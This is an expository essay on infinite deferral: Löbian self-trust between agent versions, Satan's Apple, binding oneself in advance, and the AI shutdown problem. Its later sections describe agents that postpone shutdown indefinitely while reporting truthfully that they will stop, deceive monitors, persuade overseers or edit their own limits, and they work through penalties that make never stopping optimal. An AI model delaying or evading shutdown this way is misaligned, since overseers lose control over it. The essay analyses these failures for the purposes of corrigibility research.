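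Fallenstein proves that these theories are consistent if ZFC is, so the chain avoids the flaw of an endless chain of full trust. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom in Tₙ then has no effect, so Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds the claim that this larger theory is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

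Suppose T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this, because the derivation of a contradiction can be checked step by step, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because a contradiction in Tₙ₊₁ would produce one in Tₙ. All the extra axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound.

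Knowing that the next theory is consistent is enough to trust its proofs of claims of the form "at every time, this holds", provided that a calculation can check the claim at each time. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world". Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the world survives at every time, but the world ends at time 40. If the world is computable, computing its history up to time 40 gives a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that it ends then, which contradicts the first proof. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which rules out this case, so Tₙ can also prove that the world survives.

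The same argument fails for "a press comes at some time". If Tₙ₊₁ proves this and it is false, no finite calculation contradicts it.

An open-ended requirement, such as "press the button at some time", says that something must happen eventually but sets no deadline, so no finite record can show that the agent has broken it. A dated requirement, such as "press the button by step 100", does set a deadline, and a breach is evident once that deadline passes. A permanent ban, such as "do not destroy the world", has no deadline, but a finite record can still show that the agent has broken it.

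Fallenstein's chain works for dated requirements and permanent bans. An agent with the goal "press by step 100" may rely on its successors until then. At step 100, the agent's theory can't prove that doing nothing will meet the requirement, because the theory is sound, so the agent falls back on pressing. The same distinction applies to shutdown orders.

The agent can also keep rewriting itself indefinitely. Its theories may get weaker at first, but Fallenstein shows that after some point in the chain they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength. However, the agent has to check each link separately. Łełyk and Walsh credit the discovery of such chains to H. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, and report that Peano arithmetic cannot prove all the links at once for any computable chain of consistent theories.

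### How far endless trust can go

In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018), Pakhomov and Walsh identified the limit of this kind of trust. They found a computable endless chain of theories in which each theory proves that the next is sound about claims of the form "at some time, this happens", where a calculation can check any given time. All the theories are in fact sound about such claims.

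Procrastination doesn't return here, even though "a press comes at some time" is such a claim when each version has a time limit for finding a proof. If no version ever pressed, every version would have proved the false claim that a later press was coming, and these theories don't prove false claims of that kind. So at least one version must fail to find a proof in time, and it presses. An agent can therefore trust its successors about an open-ended goal without deferring forever, as long as the trust is sound and any version without a proof acts.

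Pakhomov and Walsh also proved that no computable chain can extend this trust one level further, to claims that there is some case in which a condition holds at every time. "Some later version presses" has this form if each version can search for a proof without a time limit, because a version then presses only if, at every time, its search has found no proof. The versions in the proof with the button and the theories Tₙ could search this way.

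The logicians Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether a sequence too complex for a computer to generate could pass this limit. Łełyk and Walsh answered in December 2025 that it depends on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic. Under some descriptions, sequences only slightly more complex than computable ones do pass it. This is of little use to an AI agent, because if each version works out its successor's theory by running a program on its own, the whole sequence is computable.

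### Discounting as a way to date a goal

Discounting gave the wine's owner a stopping time, and it also turns the button goal into a claim that Fallenstein's chain can handle. An agent that maximises discounted reward does nothing only if it can prove that this leads to at least as high a total as pressing. Both totals cover infinitely many steps. But if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the steps after T can't add more than the total weight of those steps. Fallenstein and Soares show that the claim is equivalent to the following inequality for every T and T′:

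(reward from waiting up to step T) + (total weight after step T) ≥ (reward from pressing up to step T′).

Each pair of numbers requires only a finite calculation, so if the claim is false, some finite calculation shows it.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the steps start at 0, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at the step when someone first presses. Pressing at once yields 1. If nobody ever presses, waiting has yielded 0 by step T, and the total weight of all later steps is 9 × 0.9ᵀ. That weight first falls below 1 at T = 21, so a record of steps 0 to 21 is enough to refute the claim that endless waiting does as well as pressing. Without discounting, no record could refute it. But discounting also makes the agent care when the press comes, which it originally did not.

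### Certainty without proof

The paradox doesn't depend on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox affects a system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities.

A simpler version uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about a program's probable output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose there is one agent for each step. Agent n must press if the probability that a later agent presses is below 1, and may do anything if that probability is exactly 1.

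Let bₙ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent n or a later agent presses. If bₙ were below 1, then bₙ₊₁ would be below 1 too, since it covers fewer agents. Agent n would then have to press, which would make bₙ equal to 1. So bₙ must be 1 for every n. But this leaves each agent free to do anything, so it is consistent for no agent to press while all of them are certain that someone will. Each bₙ depends on bₙ₊₁, which depends on bₙ₊₂, and so on without end.

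One suggested remedy is to treat successors as fallible. An agent in such a model is more likely to choose better actions, but is never certain to choose the best one. Because any successor might fail to press the button, pressing it now could be worthwhile.

Whether an agent can rely on a later self to press the button depends on what happens when a successor fails. Suppose each successor presses with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has pressed after ten steps is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that nobody ever presses is zero. An agent that doesn't care when the press comes therefore has no reason to press now. Suppose instead that each successor has a 1 percent chance of breaking the button for good. Waiting is worth at most 0.99 and pressing now is worth 1, so the agent presses now.

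Any such risk, however small, is enough to make the agent act now, because it gains nothing by waiting. In the oracle version, a permanent risk also requires the agent to act, because it keeps the probability of a later press below 1. But the agent has to recognise the risk, and one that reasons with an overly trusting theory might "prove" that its successors can't fail.

### Whether the paradox needs an infinite future

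A natural objection is that no real agent faces infinitely many steps. If the universe or the agent's run has a known end, the last version presses the button, and the earlier versions were right to rely on it. Defenders of the paradox reply that people can see, even in the infinite case, that the button stays unpressed unless someone presses it at a particular step. A model of reasoning that misses this leaves out something people understand, and designers should hesitate to rely on it.

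The objection applies to endless chains of consistent but unsound theories. These go wrong only because there is always another version to rely on, so a known last step would correct them. A last step does not help an agent whose theory proves its own soundness. That theory is inconsistent however short the agent's life is, so even at the last step it can prove that doing nothing is fine. The Löbian obstacle doesn't need an infinite future either, since it blocks an agent's first rewrite.

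A finite future also helps only if the agent takes it into account. An agent that expects another step after what turns out to be its last will leave pressing the button to a later version that never runs. Before it defers, it should have good reason to believe both that its successor will exist and that it will choose well.

Delay can be rational over a finite number of steps for other reasons. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025), in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study games in which a group has T steps to complete a task that requires U units of work. Each agent wants the group to finish but wants to do as little of the work as possible. They find that an agent that can't see the others' reasoning tends to put off its share. It delays in the hope that someone else will do the work, whereas the agent with the button loses nothing by pressing it.

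Another objection is that real agents do not prove theorems before they act. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they argue that it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it when it needed great confidence in a successor. The informal argument about the button requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes.

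### Self-trust without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study trust between versions of an agent that maximise expected utility. They build on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and ask when a set of properties "tiles", meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They want to apply such results both to an agent's trust in its later selves and to its trust in people who intend to modify it or shut it down.

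Demski and colleagues' agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its current observation. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole plan at once. Demski and colleagues assume the environment responds only to what the agent does, not to how it decides. Any plan that involves self-modification then has the same value as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one choice never has to trust its later choices.

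In their more demanding theorem, the agent chooses one response at a time. It doesn't know which actions it will take later, only that it will use the same decision rule. Under five assumptions, it still never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues consider one assumption rather strong, which is that the agent estimates the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Another assumption limits each self-modification to changing the agent's response to one observation.

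These theorems do not guarantee that anyone will press the button. The agents with the reflective oracle are already certain that the button will be pressed, so none of them sees any benefit in modifying a successor to make it press. Yet it is consistent that none of them ever presses it. An agent may therefore see no reason to modify its later selves either because they are reliable or because it is wrong about them.

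Demski and colleagues expect that some limits on self-modification will remain in more realistic theorems, especially for agents that learn. If a modification changes infinitely many later choices, the agent can't learn how good it was, because it will never have observed all the consequences. An agent with an open-ended requirement has the same difficulty, since it never observes that it has failed.

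*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, replaces the assumption about later choices with a weaker one. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most some amount, a self-modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most that amount. Under further conditions on how the agent learns, its average error shrinks to zero over time. But the average would also shrink to zero if the agent made a serious mistake at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The guarantee is therefore useful for decisions an agent makes many times, but offers little protection when one bad rewrite or missed chance to press is permanent.

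## Binding oneself in advance

The agent with the button fails because it wrongly expects a later version of itself to press it. Eve can know exactly what her later selves will do and still lose the Garden if she cannot control them. When she decides on every piece of Satan's Apple at once, she can simply take a million pieces. Suppose instead that Satan offers her the pieces one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that she has answered every offer within an hour. As before, piece n is worth 1/2ⁿ to her and leaving the Garden is worth −1,000.

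### Eve decides piece by piece

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether Eve can bind herself and, if she can't, on how she expects each choice to affect the later ones.

If she can bind herself, she has more than two options when Satan offers piece 1. She can irrevocably commit to taking the first million pieces and no others, which leaves her no further decisions. She is then in much the same position as if she made all her choices at once.

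Suppose instead that she can't bind herself, but believes that taking piece 1 would cause her to take every later piece and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. She should refuse, because taking none of the apple is worth 0 and taking all of it is worth −999. A much weaker influence could be enough. If taking piece 1 raised her chance of taking infinitely many pieces by more than 1 in 2,000, and changed nothing else, the added risk would outweigh the half unit she gains from the piece. At piece 20, which is worth about a millionth of a unit, an increase of one in a billion would be enough.

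The difficult case is when Eve is always sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones. She can then treat those later choices as fixed, and whatever they are, she gets more apple by taking the present piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece and so lose the Garden. Foreseeing this doesn't help her, because refusing piece 1 won't save her if she is going to take all the later pieces anyway. Nor does it help to declare at the start that she will stop after a million pieces, because she can reconsider at the next one, and taking it gives her more apple at no penalty.

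To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite row of advisers. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 knows that he can't influence the others, and we can even suppose that they have all decided already. He should advise her to take piece 37, and every other adviser should do the same for his own piece. Eve loses the Garden although no adviser made a mistake or could have saved her by choosing differently. The comparison is persuasive if Eve's later selves are as far beyond her control as strangers in other cubicles, but some philosophers deny that people have so little control over their future selves.

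Evidential decision theory can give different advice to adviser 37. If he thinks the others reason as he does, his refusal is evidence that they will refuse too. If he regards them as perfect copies, he compares 0 with −999 and refuses. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning because his refusal doesn't change the others' choices. If every adviser follows the evidential advice, Eve gets no apple at all. The advice also depends on the choices being evidence about one another. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes an Eve who considers each choice independent of the rest, and she takes every piece whether she follows evidential or causal decision theory.

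Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves even if their values never change. Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens' song to change what he wants, whereas Eve wants the same things throughout. If she can't bind herself and loses the Garden, they attribute the loss to that inability, not to irrationality. Similarly, they consider Fred, the player who needs to say "1" infinitely often, irrational only if he could have formed an intention that made this more likely but didn't.

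### What to bind oneself to, and when

Binding doesn't give Eve a best plan, because however many pieces she commits to, a larger number would be better. She still needs something like a rule for which options are good enough. Meacham adopts one that accepts any option whose value is very close to the upper limit or, if there is no limit, above some very large value.

Eve can also put off binding herself. In Meacham's version of the story, Satan gives her a new chance to bind herself with every piece he offers. She can therefore take piece 1 without committing herself, bind herself to a million pieces at piece 2, and lose nothing by waiting. The same is true at piece 2 and every later piece, since after a million pieces she could still bind herself to two million. This repeats the button problem, because each of her selves may leave the binding to the next. But if she has any doubt that she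 will do it later, she has a reason to do it now.

### How strong the binding has to be

Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the observation that Eve's control over her later choices has to be extremely robust. Suppose she binds herself to refuse all further pieces, but at each later offer she has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking the piece anyway, independently of the other offers. The chance that she refuses the next m pieces is

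(1 − 1/10,000,000)ᵐ,

which goes to zero as m grows. So with probability 1 she slips at some point. An endless series of offers still lies ahead of her after that slip, so the same calculation makes a second slip certain, then a third, and so on. She is therefore certain to take infinitely many pieces and lose the Garden.

A finite series is much more forgiving.

| Number of choices | Chance of at least one slip |
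|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 100 million | 99.995% |

Eve can slip any number of times in a finite series without ruin, so the table matters more when a single slip is ruinous. Keeping the chance of any slip below 1 percent over a million choices requires the chance at each choice to be below about one in 100 million.

Eve doesn't need perfect control at every step of an endless series. If the chance of a slip at the nth offer is one ten-millionth of 1/n², the expected total number of slips is only about 1.6 in ten million. But the chances must shrink fast enough. With 1/n in place of 1/n², their sum is infinite and Eve is again certain to slip infinitely often. This certainty depends on the slips being independent. If she relies instead on a single lock that has a one-in-ten-million chance of failing altogether and otherwise holds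 forever, her expected loss is only about 0.0001.

Slips have the opposite effect on the owner of the EverBetter Wine. Suppose she always intends to wait, but at each step has a one-in-ten-million chance of absent-mindedly drinking the bottle. She is then certain to drink it eventually, after ten million steps on average, and the expected value of her drink is within two millionths of 1. Slips help the owner because she would otherwise never drink, but they make Eve lose the Garden because she loses it by acting infinitely often.

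### Meacham's objection

Meacham doubts that Eve's inability to bind herself should excuse a theory that leads her to disaster. The excuse assumes what he calls the Binding Principle, that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that they held this position. As Elga pointed out to Meacham, the principle needs some restriction. Otherwise it would excuse a rule that maximises expected utility for agents who can bind themselves and minimises it for those who can't.

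Even with that restriction, the principle affects several well-known arguments in decision theory, including one about Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing in it if she expected you to also take a second box, which always contains $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already settled, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the first. People who follow the causal theory usually leave with $1,000, and those who follow the evidential theory usually leave with $1 million. Critics of causal decision theory argue that its followers' smaller winnings count against it.

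Causal theorists can reply with cases where evidential reasoners end up poorer. In an example from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A winning bet pays more on the Red Sox and a losing bet costs less, so an evidential reasoner backs them whichever prediction she hears, and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal reasoner backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

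An evidential reasoner who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any prediction, so under the Binding Principle her losses don't count against her theory. But binding doesn't help the causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem if the predictor filled the boxes before she was born. Arntzenius and colleagues use the principle to defend causal decision theory, but it removes one of the causal theorists' replies and doesn't answer the original complaint against them.

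In another case, the Binding Principle protects causal decision theory from an objection. A man is an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo, with five hours until nightfall. Death is waiting for him in one of the cities, having reliably predicted which he will choose. If he is in neither by nightfall, jackals will eat him, which would be worse. As he walks toward Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, so he turns back toward Damascus, until he grows confident that Death is there instead. He wastes four hours in the desert and then hurries to the nearer city. Critics have used such dithering against causal decision theory. But if the man could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it, so under the Binding Principle the wasted hours are no objection to the theory.

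The principle also answers the complaint that causal decision theory fails by its own standards. If Eve used the theory to compare whole strategies, she would rank taking the first 100 pieces and then stopping above following the theory piece by piece. She would not face this conflict if she could bind herself to a strategy in advance.

Meacham thinks the principle explains away too much. Letting Eve bind herself changes the problem by giving her extra options, and her success in this easier problem doesn't show that the theory handles the original one well. He compares the principle to defending causal decision theory in the Damascus case by saying that the man would be fine if he could choose his city with a random device whose result Death couldn't predict. Such a device would help him, as omniscience would, but we still want to know what people without either should do.

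He accepts a narrower principle, that a bad result isn't the fault of any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But other rules do keep Eve in the Garden. Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent ranks complete strategies by her initial beliefs and values, then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do. Since Eve has no best strategy, she again needs a good-enough rule, and the theory permits her to stop but doesn't require it.

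Arntzenius and colleagues could reply that cohesive decision theory avoids the disaster by letting Eve act against her preferences. At piece 1,000,001 she wants more apple, could have it without penalty, and refuses. Meacham considers a related worry, that an agent should act on her current beliefs rather than her initial ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. Arntzenius and colleagues seem to be assessing Eve's individual acts, while Meacham is assessing the rule that governs them all. In the case without influence, no single refusal would have helped Eve, so it is hard to fault any of her acts. But someone choosing a rule for her before the first offer would have good reason to prefer Meacham's.

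The four-step traveller gives another reason to doubt the Binding Principle. It would leave home if it could bind itself, so the principle would excuse a rule that looks only four steps ahead. Defenders could say that the traveller's fault lies in what it values at each step, not in how it chooses. That answer depends on how one separates an agent's values from its decision rule, and if the agent is designed, its designer can change both.

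### Keeping to a plan without a lock

Meacham notes that binding can mean either having an extra option that settles the agent's later choices or having the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. The argument by Arntzenius and colleagues requires the extra option. Willpower doesn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because the theory allows her to carry out a plan only if it would also recommend each step.

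Some philosophers respond that she should sometimes keep to a plan against the theory's advice. Pruss, for instance, thinks choosing a strategy and sticking to it seems a good way to handle Satan's Apple. Edward McClennen developed this idea as resolute choice. Lotito contrasts it with two alternatives in *Resolute Choice in interaction*. A myopic agent picks whatever looks best at each point, even if this departs from her earlier plan. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices, working backward from the end, and adopts only plans she will want to complete. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even if she later prefers something else.

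A myopic Eve takes every piece. A sophisticated Eve cannot reason backward from the last piece, because there isn't one. A resolute Eve can decide to take a million pieces and stay in the Garden, if she can keep to her plan.

McClennen answers this doubt by saying that an agent can plausibly be resolute if both her earlier and later selves would do worse without resolve. Eve only partly meets this condition. At piece 1,000,001 she does better by keeping to her plan than by taking every remaining piece, but better still by taking one more piece and then stopping. The condition therefore favours resolve only if she believes that one exception would lead to endless exceptions, which is again the case in which her present choice influences the later ones.

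Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for choosing whole courses of action. Two farmers would each benefit from help with the harvest, and one farmer's crops ripen first. He is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so once she has helped him, he will gain nothing by returning the favour. She knows this, so she refuses to help unless he sincerely assures her that he will reciprocate. If he always chooses the act with the best future consequences, he can't sincerely give that assurance, and he harvests alone. He would do better as someone who chooses the best course of action as a whole and then carries out his part of it.

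The farmer would do better still by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but Gauthier points out that nobody can choose that combination as a single course, because to be sincere the farmer has to intend to help. Eve, however, can choose "take a million and one pieces and then stop" as a whole, and it beats stopping at a million. Gauthier's argument supports keeping to the best course one can choose, and she has no best course. It explains why she should think in terms of plans but not why she should keep to the one she happened to adopt.

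Michael Bratman's account of planning comes closer to what Eve needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he holds that rationality favours keeping to a plan unless there is a problem with it, and that an agent should consider how she will see matters once the plan is complete. The entry applies this to Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, yet the high ones are excruciating. If he revises his plan whenever one more step looks attractive, he will end up at a setting he bitterly regrets. So he should choose a stopping point and keep to it, and Eve can reason the same way. The argument is stronger against repeated revision than against a single revision,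 since neither of them would regret going one step further.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder test for resolute choice. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She will receive the money before she is due to drink. Gauthier and McClennen hold that if she did well to form the plan, she should drink the toxin, although by then drinking it will only make her ill. Many people find this absurd. Eve gives up much less by keeping to her plan, since she loses only a vanishingly small piece of apple.

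Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that an agent may not need a plan. Someone who is browsing the web instead of writing an important memo loses nothing by browsing for one more second, but has to stop in time to finish the memo. On their view, she can rationally do something other than what looks best at the moment, as long as she does so often enough to complete the memo. The owner of the wine would have to do so only once, by drinking when waiting looks better. Eve would have to do so for all but finitely many pieces.

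Others would add a norm for the whole sequence, such as "don't take infinitely many pieces". Bales and Benn (2020) give this approach some support from ethics in *Supererogation and sequence*. They argue that some sequences of acts beyond the call of duty and omissions of such acts are problematic, even though a person may permissibly omit such an act on any one occasion. Arntzenius and colleagues reject irreducible norms of this kind. The norm is also difficult to apply in Eve's case because it doesn't forbid any particular piece, so she can always take the current one and still comply by refusing from the next one on.

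### Predicting one's own choices

Rules that select whole plans can give bad advice to someone who won't carry them out. Meacham concedes that cohesive decision theory, his alternative to standard decision theory, has this weakness. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Standard decision theory recommends staying at home because she expects to drink.

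Such forecasts can be hard to make when an agent's present choice is evidence of what it will do later. *Rational procrastination* describes Professor Procrastinate, who keeps playing the computer game Farmville instead of making an overdue phone call. If he will make the call this afternoon, he does best to play now. If he will never make it, he does best to call now and spare himself months of guilt. But if he is about to call now, he is probably the sort of person who would also call this afternoon, so he might as well play. Once he decides to play, he has no reason to expect he will call later, so he had better call now.

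Some numbers show how his reasoning might settle. (They are an illustration.) Suppose calling now is worth −2 to him, playing now and calling later is worth −1, and never calling is worth −5. Suppose also that the chance he will call later equals his present inclination to call, p. Playing is then worth

−1 × p − 5 × (1 − p) = 4p − 5,

which equals −2 when p is 3/4. Below that, calling looks better and his inclination to call rises. Above it, playing looks better and his inclination falls. He comes to rest at 3/4, where causal decision theory gives him no reason to prefer either option. An evidential reasoner instead compares calling now with never calling, −2 with −5, and makes the call.

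The professor has also put off a book review that would take several days, and *Rational procrastination* finds no such instability in this case. If his later selves won't work on the review, starting it now is pointless, and if they will, he can leave it to them. Causal reasoning favours playing Farmville either way, so the review never gets written. For the phone call, the essay suggests he bet a colleague that he will make it by four o'clock. If the stakes are high enough, he can keep playing at noon and still have a strong reason to call as the deadline approaches.

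The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled this kind of deliberation mathematically. As *Deliberation Dynamics* explains, the agent begins with a probability for each of her options and repeatedly shifts probability toward those with higher expected utility. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that no longer changes.

Bartha and colleagues apply the model to Eve. Let qₙ be her probability of taking piece n if she has taken all the earlier ones. After n pieces, her chance of taking every remaining piece is the product qₙ₊₁ × qₙ₊₂ × qₙ₊₃ and so on. In their calculation, one refusal is enough to avoid the penalty. If every qₙ is 0.9, the infinite product is zero, so taking each piece looks safe and deliberation raises all the probabilities. If qₙ is instead 1 − 1/n², her chance of taking all the rest is 0.9 after nine pieces and 0.99 after ninety-nine. Refusing then looks better, and deliberation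 lowers the probabilities for those later pieces.

They prove that every equilibrium assigns each choice a probability of 0 or 1. To do so, they consider the sum of Eve's chances of refusing, (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₂) + ⋯.

1. If the sum is infinite, she has no chance of taking all the remaining pieces. Taking the present piece always looks better, so any probability strictly between 0 and 1 rises.
2. If the sum is finite, her chance of taking all the remaining pieces approaches 1. Beyond some piece, refusing looks better, so any probability below 1 but above 0 falls. In equilibrium, all these later probabilities must therefore be exactly 1.
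3. Now take the last piece with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, if there is one. If she is certain to refuse some later piece, taking this one looks safe and its probability rises. If she is certain to take all the later pieces, its probability falls. Either way, she isn't in equilibrium.

Eve can be certain that she will take the first 100 pieces and refuse the next, or certain that she will take them all. Both are equilibria, and the theorem gives her no reason to be in one rather than the other, so she has no single equilibrium like the professor's 3/4.

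The certainties also persist only because the model's updating rule multiplies the probability an option already has, so an option with probability 0 stays there however attractive it becomes. *Deliberation Dynamics* uses a different rule, which lets such an option recover, but under that rule Eve would have no equilibrium. If the sum of her chances of refusing were infinite, every qₙ would have to rise to 1, which would make the sum zero. If the sum were finite, the later qₙ would have to fall to 0, which would make it infinite. Better self-prediction therefore doesn't replace binding, because it can preserve Eve's certainty that she will stop but doesn't give her a reason for it.

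### What could bind an AI agent

A designer can limit an AI agent's later choices through fixed code, through enforcement by someone or something outside the agent, or through a disposition instilled in training. These methods differ in what the agent would have to do to escape them.

Suppose the program that runs the agent counts its steps and ends the run at step 10,000, whatever the agent outputs. This binds the agent in the sense Arntzenius and colleagues need, because it removes the later choices. An agent with no access to the program can't undo the limit by changing its mind. If the agent can edit or restart the program, the limit holds only as long as the agent is willing to leave it in place.

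Outside enforcement resembles Odysseus's arrangement with his crew. An overseer or a separate monitoring system can stop the agent, and the agent can't remove that power just by deciding to. The agent might still persuade the overseer, deceive the monitor or gain access to the controls. Odysseus guarded against persuasion by telling his crew not to free him even if he asked.

A trained disposition is closer to resolve than to a lock, since the agent still faces each choice. The agent usually can't rewrite its trained parameters during a run, but an unusual input or a persuasive chain of reasoning could still make it act differently. If it helps train its successors, it might also weaken the disposition in them. Dreier's point applies especially strongly here. If a million copies each make a million choices, with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of a lapse at each, the expected number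 of lapses is 100,000. That may be harmless, or even useful, if the agent only has to stop waiting at some point, but it is far too many if a single lapse could disable the outside controls.

An agent can also bind itself if it has the right tools. It might hand its credentials to an overseer, or schedule a shutdown that it has no permission to cancel. A note in its own memory to stop at step 1,000 is much weaker because it leaves the agent free to reconsider, just as Eve is after declaring that she will take only a million pieces.

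## Shutdown that is always one step away

An agent can fail to shut down without ever refusing to. If it responds to every shutdown order by agreeing to stop after one more step, it never shuts down, although each delay may look reasonable and may not disadvantage the agent. Most shutdown research has focused on agents that resist. The usual definitions of the problem don't specify how soon an agent that agrees to stop must do so.

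### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues raised the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) while studying how to build a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction by its overseers and does not work against them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. The agent should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. As it changes, it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down.

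In Elliott Thornley's (2024) narrower version, the agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition excludes agents that are easy to turn off only because they never do anything.

Thorstad replaces the button with any request to shut down and limits the problem to specified circumstances, since the desirable behaviour may vary between them. He also lets the agent encourage a shutdown request, which would be welcome if its actions were leading to a disaster. He is mainly interested in circumstances where carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Many arguments about the risks of AI assume that it is hard to design competent agents that would stop even then, and he thinks the existing arguments do not establish this.

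### Agreeing and putting it off

The word "when" in "shut down when requested" can mean "if" or "as soon as". An agent that receives the order at step 100 and stops at step 10,000 has complied under the first reading.

An agent that refuses to shut down usually leaves a trace, such as a disabled script, a blocked command or a statement that it will not stop. If it keeps putting off its shutdown instead, it may leave no such trace, because it can truthfully report at every step that it intends to stop and has one thing left to do. It may even believe that it will stop soon, like the four-step traveller, which always planned to leave home at the next step.

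*The Veto Variable* (Aaron Clark, 2026) describes a related danger in a capable agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. Any chance that people will override the agent reduces how much of its goal it can expect to achieve. If the goal includes human welfare, the agent has reason not to harm its overseers, but it can make an override less likely without harming anyone. In the extreme case, people formally keep a veto but can never make it take effect. An agent that accepts every shutdown order but keeps running would leave its overseers in that position.

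### A penalty for stopping late

Suppose that overseers order an agent to stop. It earns 1 for each further step it runs and pays a single penalty of 5 when it shuts down late, while shutting down on time pays 0. (The numbers are an illustration.) With a discount factor of 0.95, stopping k steps late is worth

(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ᵏ⁻¹) − 5 × 0.95ᵏ = 20 − 25 × 0.95ᵏ.

| Steps late | Single penalty of 5 | Charge of 2 per late step |
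|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.75 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.36 | −3.71 |
| 5 | 0.66 | −4.52 |
| 20 | 11.04 | −12.83 |
| Never stops | 20 | −20 |

With the single penalty, the agent loses by delaying one to four steps and gains by delaying longer. As the delay grows, the value rises toward 20, which is also the value of never stopping, so there is no jump at infinity. Never stopping is the agent's best plan, just as never drinking was best in the version of the wine problem where it was worth 1, so only the overseers have an infinite deferral problem.

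A larger penalty does not solve the problem. If the penalty were 1,000, the agent would lose by delaying shutdown by up to 76 steps, but never shutting down would still be worth 20 because the agent would never incur the penalty. A shorter horizon would not help either. If the agent counted only the next four steps, it could keep running for all four and earn 3.71, and the penalty would come too late to be counted.

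Making the agent more impatient has the wrong effect too, because discounting encourages it to put off an unwelcome act. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent gains by delaying only two steps. Discounting gave the wine's owner a reason to drink because it reduced what she could gain by drinking late. This agent loses by shutting down, and discounting makes that loss smaller the later it comes. The same would be true if running earned it nothing and shutting down reduced its reward by 5 at any date. Without discounting, it would be indifferent between shutdown dates, but with discounting it would prefer each date to the one before.

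Replacing the single penalty with a penalty of 2 for each late step makes prompt shutdown the agent's best option, because it then has a net loss of 1 for every step it runs after the shutdown order. To set the penalty, the overseers have to know roughly how much the agent gains from each step, since a penalty of 2 would not deter an agent that gains 3.

They should also be careful about keeping the single penalty alongside the charge, because a severe penalty would give an agent that had missed its deadline a reason never to stop. Suppose the agent is already late, perhaps by accident, and faces a penalty of P for stopping. It loses P if it stops now and 1 + 0.95P if it stops one step later. If P is above 20, it loses less by waiting, and the same will be true at the next step.

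### Agents with positive and negative rewards

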